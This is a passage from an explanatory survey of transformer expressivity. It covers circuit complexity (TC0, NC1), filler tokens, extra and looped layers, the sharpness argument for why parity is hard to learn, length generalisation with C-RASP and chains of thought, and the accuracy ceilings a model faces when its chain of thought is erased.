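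A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would need only slightly better size bounds, because the shuffle problem contains smaller copies of itself. Suppose constant-depth circuits with N<sup>10</sup> wires could find the net effect of N shuffles. We could then cut the list of shuffles into blocks of m and use a small circuit for each block. There are N/m blocks with m<sup>10</sup> wires each, so the total is N·m<sup>9</sup> wires. This leaves a list of N/m net effects, and we repeat the process on that list. If m is N<sup>1/900</sup>, each round takes at most N<sup>1.01</sup> wires and 900 rounds finish the list, so the depth is huge but still constant.

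So if TC0 were equal to NC1, constant-depth circuits for shuffles would need barely more than N wires. Proving that these circuits need more than N<sup>1.01</sup> wires at every constant depth would therefore separate the classes. Allender and Koucký used this kind of argument in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that the best known lower bounds have the form N<sup>1+1/c<sup>d</sup></sup> for circuits of depth d, where c is a constant greater than 1. The known value of c is about 2.4, so the exponent is about 1.0002 at depth 10 and approaches 1 as the depth grows.

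These bounds are also too weak for transformers without a mask. Chen and colleagues note that turning one attention layer into a circuit takes at least on the order of N<sup>2</sup> wires. They also show that a version of their theorem for models without a mask would imply a breakthrough in circuit theory. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the random restrictions behind the bounds for hard attention don't help, because they don't work on symmetric functions such as majority, whose value depends only on how many inputs are 1. Fixing most inputs of an AND gate at random almost always settles its output, but the fixed inputs of a majority gate tend to split nearly evenly between 0 and 1, so the few free ones can still determine the output.

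### The complexity results of 2026

AI systems settled many questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but they left open whether P equals NP and whether TC0 equals NC1. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to being resolved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates TC0 from NC1.

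One of those results, about the middle of the ladder, shows that a machine with logarithmic memory gains nothing from flipping coins. In November, William Hoza proved a related theorem, NL = UL (ECCC, 2026), which says that every problem in NL can be solved by a guessing machine that never has more than one successful sequence of guesses. These theorems show that classes with different definitions are the same, but not that any class on the ladder is larger than another.

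The most prominent separation was the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign replaced by a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix with polynomially many gates, but Valiant conjectured that they can't compute the permanent with polynomially many.

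Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the number of gates must grow at least like

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant c > 0 in Anthropic's proof, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3 in OpenAI's. Both bounds exceed every polynomial, though they are far below the roughly 2<sup>n</sup> gates of the best known method. They hold in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent and the determinant are the same.

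The theorem doesn't separate any classes of Boolean circuits. An algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, and it has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit can manipulate individual bits and only has to give the right answer for each input. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker for this reason. As an example of the difference, he notes that deciding whether some input makes a two-level circuit of AND and OR gates output 1 is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy using random numbers.

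Even a proof of the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would not settle whether TC0 circuits can combine shuffles or evaluate other circuits. The counterpart is the claim that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log N)<sup>2</sup> cannot count the solutions of NP problems. Such counting problems are at least as hard as NP, so a lower bound for them would not imply one for these two tasks.

Two other lower bounds from November concern problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices with arithmetic circuits takes about n<sup>2.25</sup> operations, which matches an algorithm from October. Bill Gasarch describes the result in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). OpenAI's manuscript also has a lower bound for checking whether all the numbers in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of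 OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends this bound to Boolean circuits with two-input gates, whose size must grow faster than the length of the list. But a TC0 circuit can compute all the entries of a matrix product in parallel, and it can check a list by comparing every pair of numbers at once. The new bounds concern the total work these problems take, whereas the ladder depends on how much of it has to happen in sequence.

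The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the ladder either. The hypothesis said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables n. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's new algorithm solves it in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. This is less than exponential but still much more than polynomial. All the problems on the ladder were already solvable in polynomial time, and the conjectures about them concern circuit depth.

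The refutation does undermine a different claim about transformers, that computing attention exactly must take about N<sup>2</sup> operations. The usual argument for this claim assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the refuted hypothesis and therefore also false. It implied that nearly quadratic time is needed to decide whether any two of N bit vectors have a dot product of zero, meaning there is no position where both have a 1. Attention scores are dot products, so a fast enough exact method for attention would also solve this problem faster.

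That argument no longer supports the claim, but the claim may still be true. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can be true for other reasons, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention. The quadratic limit on what a single pass can compute holds either way, because it assumes only that about N<sup>2</sup> operations are *enough* to simulate the pass. A much faster way to compute attention exactly would make that limit stricter.

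## What filler tokens and extra layers change

A chain of thought gives a model more computation by running more passes. We can also add computation within a single pass. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the input, add positions to compute on, and extra layers add sequential steps.

The model doesn't have to generate filler tokens, so it processes them in the same pass as the input. If filler tokens double the length of the sequence, the model computes about four times as many attention scores, but in the same number of layers. Doubling the number of layers instead only doubles the number of scores, but the model has to run twice as many layers in sequence.

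### A dot for each pair

Dots can help when a problem involves more combinations than the input has tokens. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero, where we add each digit separately and drop the carries. With the numbers A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, six dots can examine one pair each:

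| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 70 | 27 | 18 | 97 | 88 | 35 |
| Third number needed | 30 | 83 | 92 | 13 | 22 | 75 |
| Is it in the list? | no | no | no | yes (D) | yes (C) | yes (B) |

In one layer, each dot attends to its two numbers and adds them. In the next layer, each dot searches the list for a third number that completes the required sum. The last position then checks whether any dot found one, using the same search that computes OR. Twelve numbers form 220 triples but only 66 pairs, and one dot per pair is enough because a layer compares every dot with every number.

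Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer models on this task. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the models were 100 per cent accurate with dots and 66 per cent accurate without them, which is close to guessing. On lists of six numbers, they learned the task with or without dots. To check that the model computed something useful at the dots, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. With 60 per cent of the dots, the model was 98 per cent accurate. This fits the method in the table, because the model had about twice as many dots as there were pairs.

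The models needed a lot of help to learn to use the dots. Half of their training examples had the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. When every example had only dots, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71 per cent. Examples with a more natural chain of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier results, did not help in eight of nine runs. A model cannot directly reproduce such a chain with dots, because each layer processes all the dots at the same time.

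The experiment also doesn't prove that the dots were necessary. Pfau and colleagues cite an estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM without dots for lists of up to 10,000 numbers. They consider this unrealistic for trained models, so the gap they found may reflect what transformers learn in training rather than what their weights can express.

### Exactly AC0 and exactly TC0

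*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* extends the method from pairs to any fixed number of positions. With N<sup>k</sup> filler tokens, each token can stand for one choice of k positions. The transformer computes these positions by repeatedly dividing the token's number by N and keeping the remainders. For example, if N is 10 and we count from 0, token 472 stands for positions 4, 7 and 2.

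Each filler token can check facts about the input positions given by its digits. For example, token 472 can check whether positions 4 and 7 hold the same symbol. To test whether there is a third position with some property, it averages over tokens 470 to 479, which share its first two digits, and checks whether the average is above zero. Comparing the average with ½ instead tests whether more than half of the possible third positions have the property. Each additional "there is", "for every" or "for more than half" takes another layer.

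Logical formulas with these phrases can describe every problem in TC0 if "more than half" may refer to pairs of positions. A model with averaging hard attention, log precision and polynomially many filler tokens can therefore solve every problem in TC0. It cannot solve any others, because even with polynomially many extra positions, the model is equivalent to a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no polynomial number of filler tokens is enough for the model to compute the net effect of N shuffles.

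The number of filler tokens may be enormous. A formula about three positions in an input of 1,000 tokens needs a billion of them.

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use filler tokens to represent a circuit, with one token for each gate and one for each wire. One transformer layer copies the values of finished gates to their outgoing wires, and the next combines the values of the incoming wires at each gate, so each level of the circuit takes two layers. Softmax models with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if they store each number in a constant number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if they have logarithmic precision.

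London and Kanade proved that polynomially many filler tokens let constant-precision models solve strictly more problems, if each input length may have its own model. A model without filler tokens has an equivalent circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of N, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. If a single simple program must produce the models for all lengths, their proof covers only models with the same fixed number of layers, and it needs somewhat more than polynomially many filler tokens. They could not prove a strict difference for log precision, which they attribute to how little anyone can prove about circuits with majority gates. Their constant-precision result also assumes that numbers stay at the maximum when they grow too large. If they wrap round to the bottom of the range instead, the model can count in cycles and is no longer confined to AC0.

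Many other choices that theorists make don't matter once there are enough filler tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* considers the total number of bits at each position, which is the width of the vector times the precision, or number of bits per entry. For N positions, this total must grow at least like log N, or there won't be enough bits to tell all the positions apart. A million positions need about 20 bits, which could be one entry of 20 bits or 20 entries of one bit. The model reaches TC0 if the precision grows, but only AC0 if just the width grows. Beyond that, making the vectors wider, using more than log precision, or replacing softmax attention with averaging hard attention doesn't change what the model can compute.

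### Dots can get round the causal mask

Under a causal mask, only the last input token can attend to the whole input, but every filler token placed after the input can. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* uses this to simulate a model without a mask. If the unmasked model has four layers, the masked one gets four blocks of N filler tokens, where N is the input length, and each block computes one layer from the block before it.

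Filler tokens help when a question comes at the end of a long text. Pfau and colleagues tested a second task in which the model had to count the pairs of numbers that add up to zero. The numbers were disguised in one of ten ways, and only the last token revealed which. The earlier positions could not undo the disguise because the mask hid that token from them. Accuracy was 94 per cent with filler tokens and 79 per cent without. Similarly, a masked model had to use about one layer for each leg of a train journey, but filler tokens after the question remove that limit because they can join the legs in pairs once the lines are known.

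London and Kanade suspected that the mask also makes parity hard to learn, and trained two-layer models on strings of 20 to 300 bits. The masked model without dots had fallen to chance accuracy by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and keeping the mask but adding N dots worked even better.

When trained only on the final answer, none of these models beat guessing at any length, so the training added a label for each dot. The j-th dot's label is 1 if the string has at least j ones and 0 otherwise. For 10110, with three 1s, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last position can then find the parity by alternately adding and subtracting the labels. Here 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. The comparison with the masked model without dots is not quite fair, because the two were trained on different labels. The masked model's positions cannot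 attend to the whole string, so its labels were the parities of prefixes.

### Why dots do not rescue hard attention

By contrast, Amiri and colleagues proved that no polynomial number of dots lets a transformer with unique hard attention compute parity. Adding D dots to N bits gives an input of N + D tokens. In a single pass, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, whose average sensitivity is at most a constant times some power of log(N + D). The average sensitivity of parity is N, however many dots follow the bits, so D must grow faster than any polynomial in N. If the bound were exactly (log<sub>2</sub>(N + D))<sup>2</sup>, for example, 1,000 bits would need more than three billion dots.

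Amiri and colleagues give a construction that works with 2<sup>N</sup> dots, one for each possible string of N bits. In the first layer, each dot checks the input for a bit that differs from its own string, and only the dot whose string matches the input finds none. In the second layer, the last position reads that dot, whose position vector already contains the answer. For 20 bits this takes about a million dots, whereas an ordinary chain of thought takes 20 tokens.

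The theorem doesn't conflict with London and Kanade's experiment, because they used softmax attention. At each dot, their model has to compare the number of 1s with a threshold, which a softmax head can do by averaging over the bits but a hard-attention head cannot. Amiri and colleagues also trained softmax models on parity with rows of dots, but the dots helped much less than written prefix parities, even when there were far more dots than input bits. This agrees with London and Kanade's finding that the model needs labels for the partial results as well as dots.

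### Doubling the reach of every position

Extra layers help with a different kind of problem, in which the steps depend on one another. The layers can combine the steps in pairs, as with the shuffles of five objects. A lift that serves floors 0, 1 and 2 illustrates how this works inside a transformer. The command "up" does nothing on the top floor, and "down" does nothing on the bottom floor.

We don't need to know where the lift is to work out what a command would do from each floor. "Up" takes floors 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 2, which we can write as 122. "Down" is 001. In each round, every position fetches such a rule from further back and applies its own rule after it:

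| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | up | up | down | up |
| Rule for this command | 122 | 122 | 001 | 122 |
| After round 1: last two commands | 122 | 222 | 011 | 112 |
| After round 2: last four commands | 122 | 222 | 111 | 222 |

Each position reads from one place back in round 1 and two places back in round 2. At position 4, for example, round 2 applies 112 after 222, which gives 222, so the lift ends on the top floor wherever it started. The distance doubles each round, to 4, 8 and then 16 places, and after ten rounds every position covers 1,024 commands.

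Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that this works for every machine with finite memory. For a machine with q states, the vectors need a width proportional to q, and the number of layers grows like log N. They call any method with far fewer layers than steps a *shortcut*.

Liu and colleagues derive shortcuts with a constant number of layers for many machines. They use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks a machine down into simple parts, somewhat as a number breaks down into primes. A constant number of layers is enough if the parts are only counters that keep a remainder and memory cells that commands can overwrite. The other machines contain something like the shuffles of five objects, and no constant number of layers is enough for them unless TC0 equals NC1. The lift has an especially short method. The model finds the last time the top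 or bottom floor stopped the lift, then adds up the moves since then. In a slightly modified transformer, this takes two layers however many floors there are.

Liu and colleagues also found that models can learn shortcuts through training. They trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 steps. For every machine, including the shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate. But accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences, and models trained on parity with equal chances of 0 and 1 made more mistakes when the share of 1s changed. A model that counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd will fail on counts that were rare in training.

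### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues' construction uses different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, achieved the same logarithmic depth with a looped transformer. The repeated block has eight layers, and the model runs it log<sub>2</sub> N times, rounded up, before nine final layers. For 1,024 steps this comes to 89 layers, but the model only has to store the weights of 17. An ordinary transformer with separate weights for every layer can do the job in

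$$4\lceil\log_2 N\rceil+5$$

layers, which is 45 for 1,024 steps. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.) It needs fewer because the looped version spends some of its layers working out which positions should act in the current round.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the number of layers can grow more slowly than the other resources that add computation. With a fixed number of layers, combining N shuffles would take a chain of thought that grows faster than log N, or more than polynomially many filler tokens or entries per vector.

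### Finding paths with dots and layers together

Some problems need both more positions and more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal use both to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of n points. The input is a table with one token for each pair of points (i, j), and each token shows whether the pair has a direct link. The n³ filler tokens come after the table, one for each triple (i, k, j).

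In each round, the filler token for (i, k, j) checks whether the model has already found both a path from i to k and one from k to j. The token for (i, j) then checks the triples (i, k, j) for every k and records a path if any of them succeeded. Each round doubles the maximum path length that the model can detect. On a one-way road through towns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first round finds paths from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. In the second round, the triple (1, 3, 5) joins them into a path from 1 to 5.

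Each round takes two layers, and the whole method takes 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 18 layers. A model with 32 layers could therefore handle 128 points, but it would need 2.1 million filler tokens. A model with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion points, but it would need about 10<sup>28</sup> filler tokens, so the number of tokens would limit the model before the number of layers did.

### Layers as rounds of communication

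Computer scientists already had a theory of how many rounds such problems take. In *massively parallel computation*, many machines each hold a small part of the data. In each round, they compute on what they have and then exchange messages, but no machine may receive more than fits in its memory. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a transformer can simulate R rounds with R + 1 layers if each machine's memory is small enough. They also proved that the machines can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L.

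Transformers can therefore use methods designed for networks of machines. One such method finds which points in a graph are connected, using a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected points. It doesn't need n³ filler tokens, but the width of the vectors must grow as a small power of the input length.

The correspondence also suggests that transformers can't do much better than logarithmic depth. Researchers believe that parallel machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. Sanford and colleagues show that if this is true, transformers need about that many layers too, unless their width grows nearly as fast as the input.

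Sanford and colleagues also studied a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. A number of layers proportional to log k is enough, and their trained models showed the same scaling. Unlike the train journeys, this task allows doubling even with a causal mask, because every jump follows the same rule and the model can combine jumps before it sees a question.

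### What loops add to filler tokens

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows exactly what a model gains if it has polynomially many filler tokens and also repeats a block of layers about log N times. With log precision, it can solve the problems in TC1, which is like TC0 except that the depth of the circuits may grow in proportion to log N. The proof uses complete problems. The filler tokens write out a translation of the input into a complete problem, and the loops solve that problem. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* adds the corresponding results for constant precision:

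| In addition to the input, the model has | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many filler tokens | AC0 | TC0 |
| The same, with about log N loops | AC1 | TC1 |
| The same, with about (log N)<sup>d</sup> loops | AC<sup>d</sup> | TC<sup>d</sup> |
| A chain of thought of polynomial length | P | P |

Both AC1 and TC1 contain the problems of combining shuffles, evaluating formulas and finding paths. The models in the first three rows probably can't evaluate arbitrary circuits, because that problem is complete for P. A model with a chain of thought can solve such problems, but it has to generate its tokens one after another.

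*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* describes work by Xu and Sato (2026) in which loops are more efficient for parallel computation, but a chain of thought with randomly chosen tokens has advantages for approximate counting and sampling, under certain assumptions.

Looped models, once only a theoretical device, have begun to scale to general language modelling, according to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026). *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) presents LOTUS, a model that combines loops with padding. Its extra positions hold vectors instead of dots, and every loop refines all of them at once.

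### How long an input a fixed model can handle

A real model usually has a fixed number of layers, but we can still use the formulas for growing depth to find an input length that those layers are certain to cover. For machines with a finite memory, including those that track shuffles of five objects, Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives 64 steps for a model with 32 layers and 262,144 steps for one with 80. Some setting of the weights lets each model handle that many steps without filler tokens or a chain of thought.

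These lengths are guarantees, and a model may manage more. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track even shuffles of five objects, meaning those made up of an even number of swaps. These are as hard in theory as all the shuffles together. For each depth, they measured the longest sequence that the best model could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The results fit the line

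$$\text{layers}=4.8\log_2 N-15.8.$$

Doubling the length took nearly five more layers, compared with four in the construction. But for 24 layers, the line gives about 310 steps, while the construction guarantees only 16.

Width was a poor substitute for depth. Doubling the width of six-layer models let them follow only about seven more steps.

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, every fixed model must fail on shuffles at some length, but the conjecture doesn't determine that length. For a model with 80 layers, it is more than 262,144 steps, so the theoretical limit can't explain why such a model fails on a sequence of 100 steps. Either training didn't find suitable weights, or the model uses its layers for other things.

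## What training finds and what language models do in one pass

Transformers can compute parity in one pass but rarely learn to do so on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this gap by examining how very small weight changes affect a model that computes parity.

### Why training rarely finds parity

Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error. A minimum is a setting of the weights with a low loss. It is flat if nearby weights do almost as well, and sharp if they do much worse. Training tends to end in flat minima.

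Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by adding a small random change to all the weights and averaging the squared change in the output over all inputs of length N. The correct outputs are 1 and −1. They prove that on long enough inputs, even for arbitrarily small changes to the weights, the sharpness is at least about

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{N},$$

provided the vectors are wide compared with the number of layers. For parity, where flipping any bit changes the answer, the average sensitivity is N and the bound is 1. A model that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would also have a squared error of 1, so a tiny change to the weights can make a parity model useless on long inputs. For majority, the average sensitivity grows only like √N, so the bound approaches zero. For AND it approaches zero even faster.

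The sharpness comes from the way attention averages. One bit's effect on other positions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but for parity every flip must reverse the output, so the model has to magnify tiny differences. In Hahn and Rofin's model, layer normalisation does this by dividing by a spread close to zero. If a slight change to the weights raises the spread from 0.001 to 0.1, a difference of 0.001 becomes 0.01 instead of 1, and the signal is lost. The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues needs no layer normalisation, but its position vectors grow with N. The theorem assumes they stay bounded, so it does not cover this construction.

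To test the theorem, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, using strings of 4 to 30 bits and ten random starting points for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In models learning the parity of 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly at the moment the sharpness jumped. These figures cover only the runs in which training succeeded.

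A chain of thought removes the problem, because each prefix parity depends on just two bits, the previous prefix parity and the next input bit. Models trained to write the prefix parities had low sharpness even on strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem also helps explain why models that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Even if the perfect weights would work at every length, training only gets close to them, and on long enough inputs that isn't sufficient. But the theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and models without a causal mask, and it describes the minima rather than the path training takes. It also doesn't imply that every low-sensitivity function is easy to learn.

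*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the sensitivity argument to degree, the number of bits in the largest parity needed to write a function as a sum of parities. A feed-forward network that turns a count of 1s into a parity must approximate a function that switches between two values each time the count increases by one. The paper argues that a higher degree therefore requires larger weights and makes the loss rise more steeply around its minimum.

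### Learning AND when the relevant bits are hidden

By Hahn and Rofin's measure, AND should not be hard to learn. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* that a single softmax head cannot solve AND unless training also supplies intermediate results. Their theorem is about a different task, so it does not contradict the six-weight construction.

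In their task, the answer is the AND of only k of the N bits, where k is a fixed share of N, such as half. Nobody tells the learner which k bits matter. It gets random strings with the correct answers, and it has to name the relevant bits. Hu and colleagues prove that even with exponentially many examples, the expected error in judging whether a given bit matters is at least

$$\min\left(\frac{k}{N},\;1-\frac{k}{N}\right),$$

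minus a negligible amount. If all N bits matter, as in ordinary AND, then k = N and the bound is zero.

The function is hard to learn because random examples contain almost no information about which bits are relevant. In a random string, all k relevant bits are 1 with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>. With N = 200 and k = 100, a million examples will almost certainly all have the answer 0. Each such example rules out only the sets of relevant bits that lie entirely among its 1s. A string with exactly 100 ones rules out one set out of about 9 × 10<sup>58</sup>.

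This argument doesn't depend on attention or gradient descent, so the same bound holds for any learner. The answers are still easy to predict on random strings, since a model that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one in 2<sup>100</sup> of them. The task would also be easy to learn from the right examples. When a string has a single 0, the answer is 0 exactly when that bit matters, so N such strings are enough to identify all the relevant bits.

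The intermediate results in the positive half of the theorem work in a similar way. Hu and colleagues divide the relevant bits into pairs and give the learner the AND of each pair, which is 1 in a quarter of random strings. Each bit in a pair is 1 together with the pair's AND in a quarter of the examples, while any other bit is 1 together with it in only an eighth. This difference is large enough for one step of gradient descent to move nearly all the attention weight to the right two bits, about half to each. The attention weights in their model depend only on position, so, unlike the six-weight head, this head can't search for a 0.

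Hu and colleagues agree that one head can express AND, but their theorem adds a warning about training data. On long, uniformly random strings, almost every answer for ordinary AND is also 0, so a model could reach a tiny loss without using the input.

### Predicting which solutions work on longer inputs

A model may learn a task on short inputs and still fail on long ones. Theorists predict when this will happen by using C-RASP, a programming language in which programs can use other positions only by counting. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved the theorem behind these predictions in 2025, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

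The theorem is about an idealised learner that is given the correct answers for all inputs up to some length and picks a transformer that is as simple as possible while fitting them perfectly. In this transformer, interactions between positions may depend only on how far apart they are, and must vanish beyond some distance. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the training inputs are long enough, the learner picks a transformer that also works on longer inputs.

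The program for AND, for example, is "the number of 0s so far is zero". This rule is the same at every length, so training that favors simple rules should find one that also works on longer strings. The theory predicts that transformers trained on short inputs will also compute AND, compute majority and match one type of bracket on longer ones. It makes no such prediction for parity, which has no C-RASP program.

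Kraus and colleagues report that these predictions have been highly accurate in experiments. Models without position vectors tend to generalise on tasks that have a C-RASP program and to fail on tasks that don't. A variant of C-RASP with some information about positions plays the same role for models with position vectors. The guarantee is limited, because real training doesn't search for the simplest transformer and the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be.

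### Length generalisation with a chain of thought

In principle, a chain of thought lets a transformer solve every problem in P. Kraus and colleagues proved that the class of solvable problems is much smaller if the model must also handle chains longer than those it trained on. If the chain uses a fixed, finite set of symbols and a C-RASP program can produce each of its tokens, the problem is in TC0. For a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner must therefore fail at some longer lengths, however long its training examples are.

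For parity, C-RASP can produce a chain that alternates "even" and "odd" until it has more tokens than the input has 1s. For 1101, which has three 1s, the chain is even, odd, even, odd, and its last token is the answer. At each step the model only needs to compare the two counts and look at the last token. The more obvious chain, which lists the prefix parities, requires the model to find the next unread bit each time, and this kind of lookup by position tends to fail on longer inputs.

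Simulating a Turing machine is harder because the model has to find what the machine last wrote in a particular cell. Kraus and colleagues solve this by modifying the format in two ways. Every cell gets its own label, called a signpost, which the chain repeats whenever the head visits the cell. The chain also records changes in a cell's value instead of the value itself. If the entries for a cell are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", there is one more change to 1 than to 0, so the cell now holds a 1. The model can compute this by counting, without finding the last entry.

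With these changes, the idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine at longer lengths, although the number of different signposts has to grow with the size of the problem. In experiments, ordinary chains of thought for parity, logical formulas and shuffles did not generalise to longer inputs, but signposts and records of changes helped. They also helped when Kraus and colleagues used them in prompts for existing language models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

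*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent instead of an idealised learner. Its one-layer model follows a state through a series of commands, writing down each new state. The model learns to do this for short series, but whether it can solve much longer ones depends on the commands. If exactly one command leads from any state to any other, as with the turns of a dial, it can. If many commands have the same effect on a state, it solves series only up to a constant multiple of the training length, because some of its attention goes to irrelevant commands.

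Training the model on its own chains overcomes this limit. In each round, the model labels examples of a length it can already handle. Training on those examples then lets it handle series twice as long, so it reaches length N after about log N rounds. Each step of the task has its own variable name, which seems to serve the same purpose as a signpost.

Models can also learn to use a chain of thought without seeing any examples of one. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified one-layer transformer that starts at a point on one of two separate paths and has to name the end of that path. Training rewards only the final answer. If enough of the examples start near the end, the model learns to follow the path one point at a time, and it can then follow longer paths than those in training. Without these easy examples,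 it learns almost nothing even in exponential time. The easy examples help because an untrained model sometimes gets them right by luck, which gives training something to reinforce.

### The ceiling of a task

These results describe what a model can learn to write. *Ceiling of a Task* instead examines how well a trained model can do without its chain. It defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If we replace the chain with filler or a repeat of the question, the model computes its final answer in a constant number of passes, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

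A worst-case result, such as "no TC0 circuit solves this problem on every input", doesn't set a useful ceiling on accuracy, because a circuit might fail on only one input in a billion. For even shuffles of five objects, there is a much stronger limit. There are 60 possible results, and on random lists of shuffles no TC0 circuit can be right noticeably more often than one time in 60, the rate expected from guessing. He and colleagues derive this from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola.

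The proof turns any list of shuffles into a random one. We insert a random shuffle followed by its reverse between each pair of neighbours, add another random shuffle at each end, and then merge each original shuffle with the added ones next to it. The new list looks completely random, but we can still work out the original result from the new result. If a circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, we could solve any list, including the hardest, by running the circuit on many randomized versions of it and combining the answers.

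This ceiling depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. For models with constant precision, He and colleagues use parity instead, which needs no conjecture because AC0 circuits can't compute the parity of random strings noticeably better than by guessing.

### Testing the ceiling on small models

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on three problems with 60 possible answers each. They trained some models to write the running result after every step, and others to answer without a chain of thought. The table gives accuracies for 128 steps.

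| Problem | Ceiling | With its chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dial with 60 settings | 1 | 1 | About 1/60 | About 1 |
| Even shuffles of four objects, and a dial with five settings | 1 | 1 | About 1/60 | About 1/4 |
| Even shuffles of five objects | About 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 1 | About 1/60 | About 1/60 |

For shuffles of five objects, accuracy without the chain was between 0.0148 and 0.0188 at all lengths from 8 to 128, close to 1/60 (0.0167). The type of replacement (filler, random tokens or a fixed template) made no difference. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer didn't help either. On lists of 32 shuffles, models trained this way scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

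Erasing a chain doesn't measure the limit of what a model can compute in one pass, although He and colleagues present these numbers as an exact match with the theory. One pass can solve the problems in the first two rows at every length, but the models still fell to chance on both because they had only learned to answer from a finished chain. The chain-trained models also failed on eight five-object shuffles because of their training rather than a lack of layers, since four-layer models trained without a chain could follow about 30.

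The second row also shows that training does not always find a solution that is expressible. The models without a chain of thought learned the part of the answer that depends only on how often each command occurs, which narrows 60 possibilities to four. They guessed among those four, although a constant-depth circuit can compute the correct one.

Depth limited the models trained without a chain on shuffles of five objects, even though He and colleagues gave them the correct running result at every position to make learning easier. Models with two layers stayed accurate for only about the first 8 shuffles, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Giving them longer lists did not increase these numbers. The line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own models gives only about 31 steps for eight layers, which suggests that training details matter as well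 as depth.

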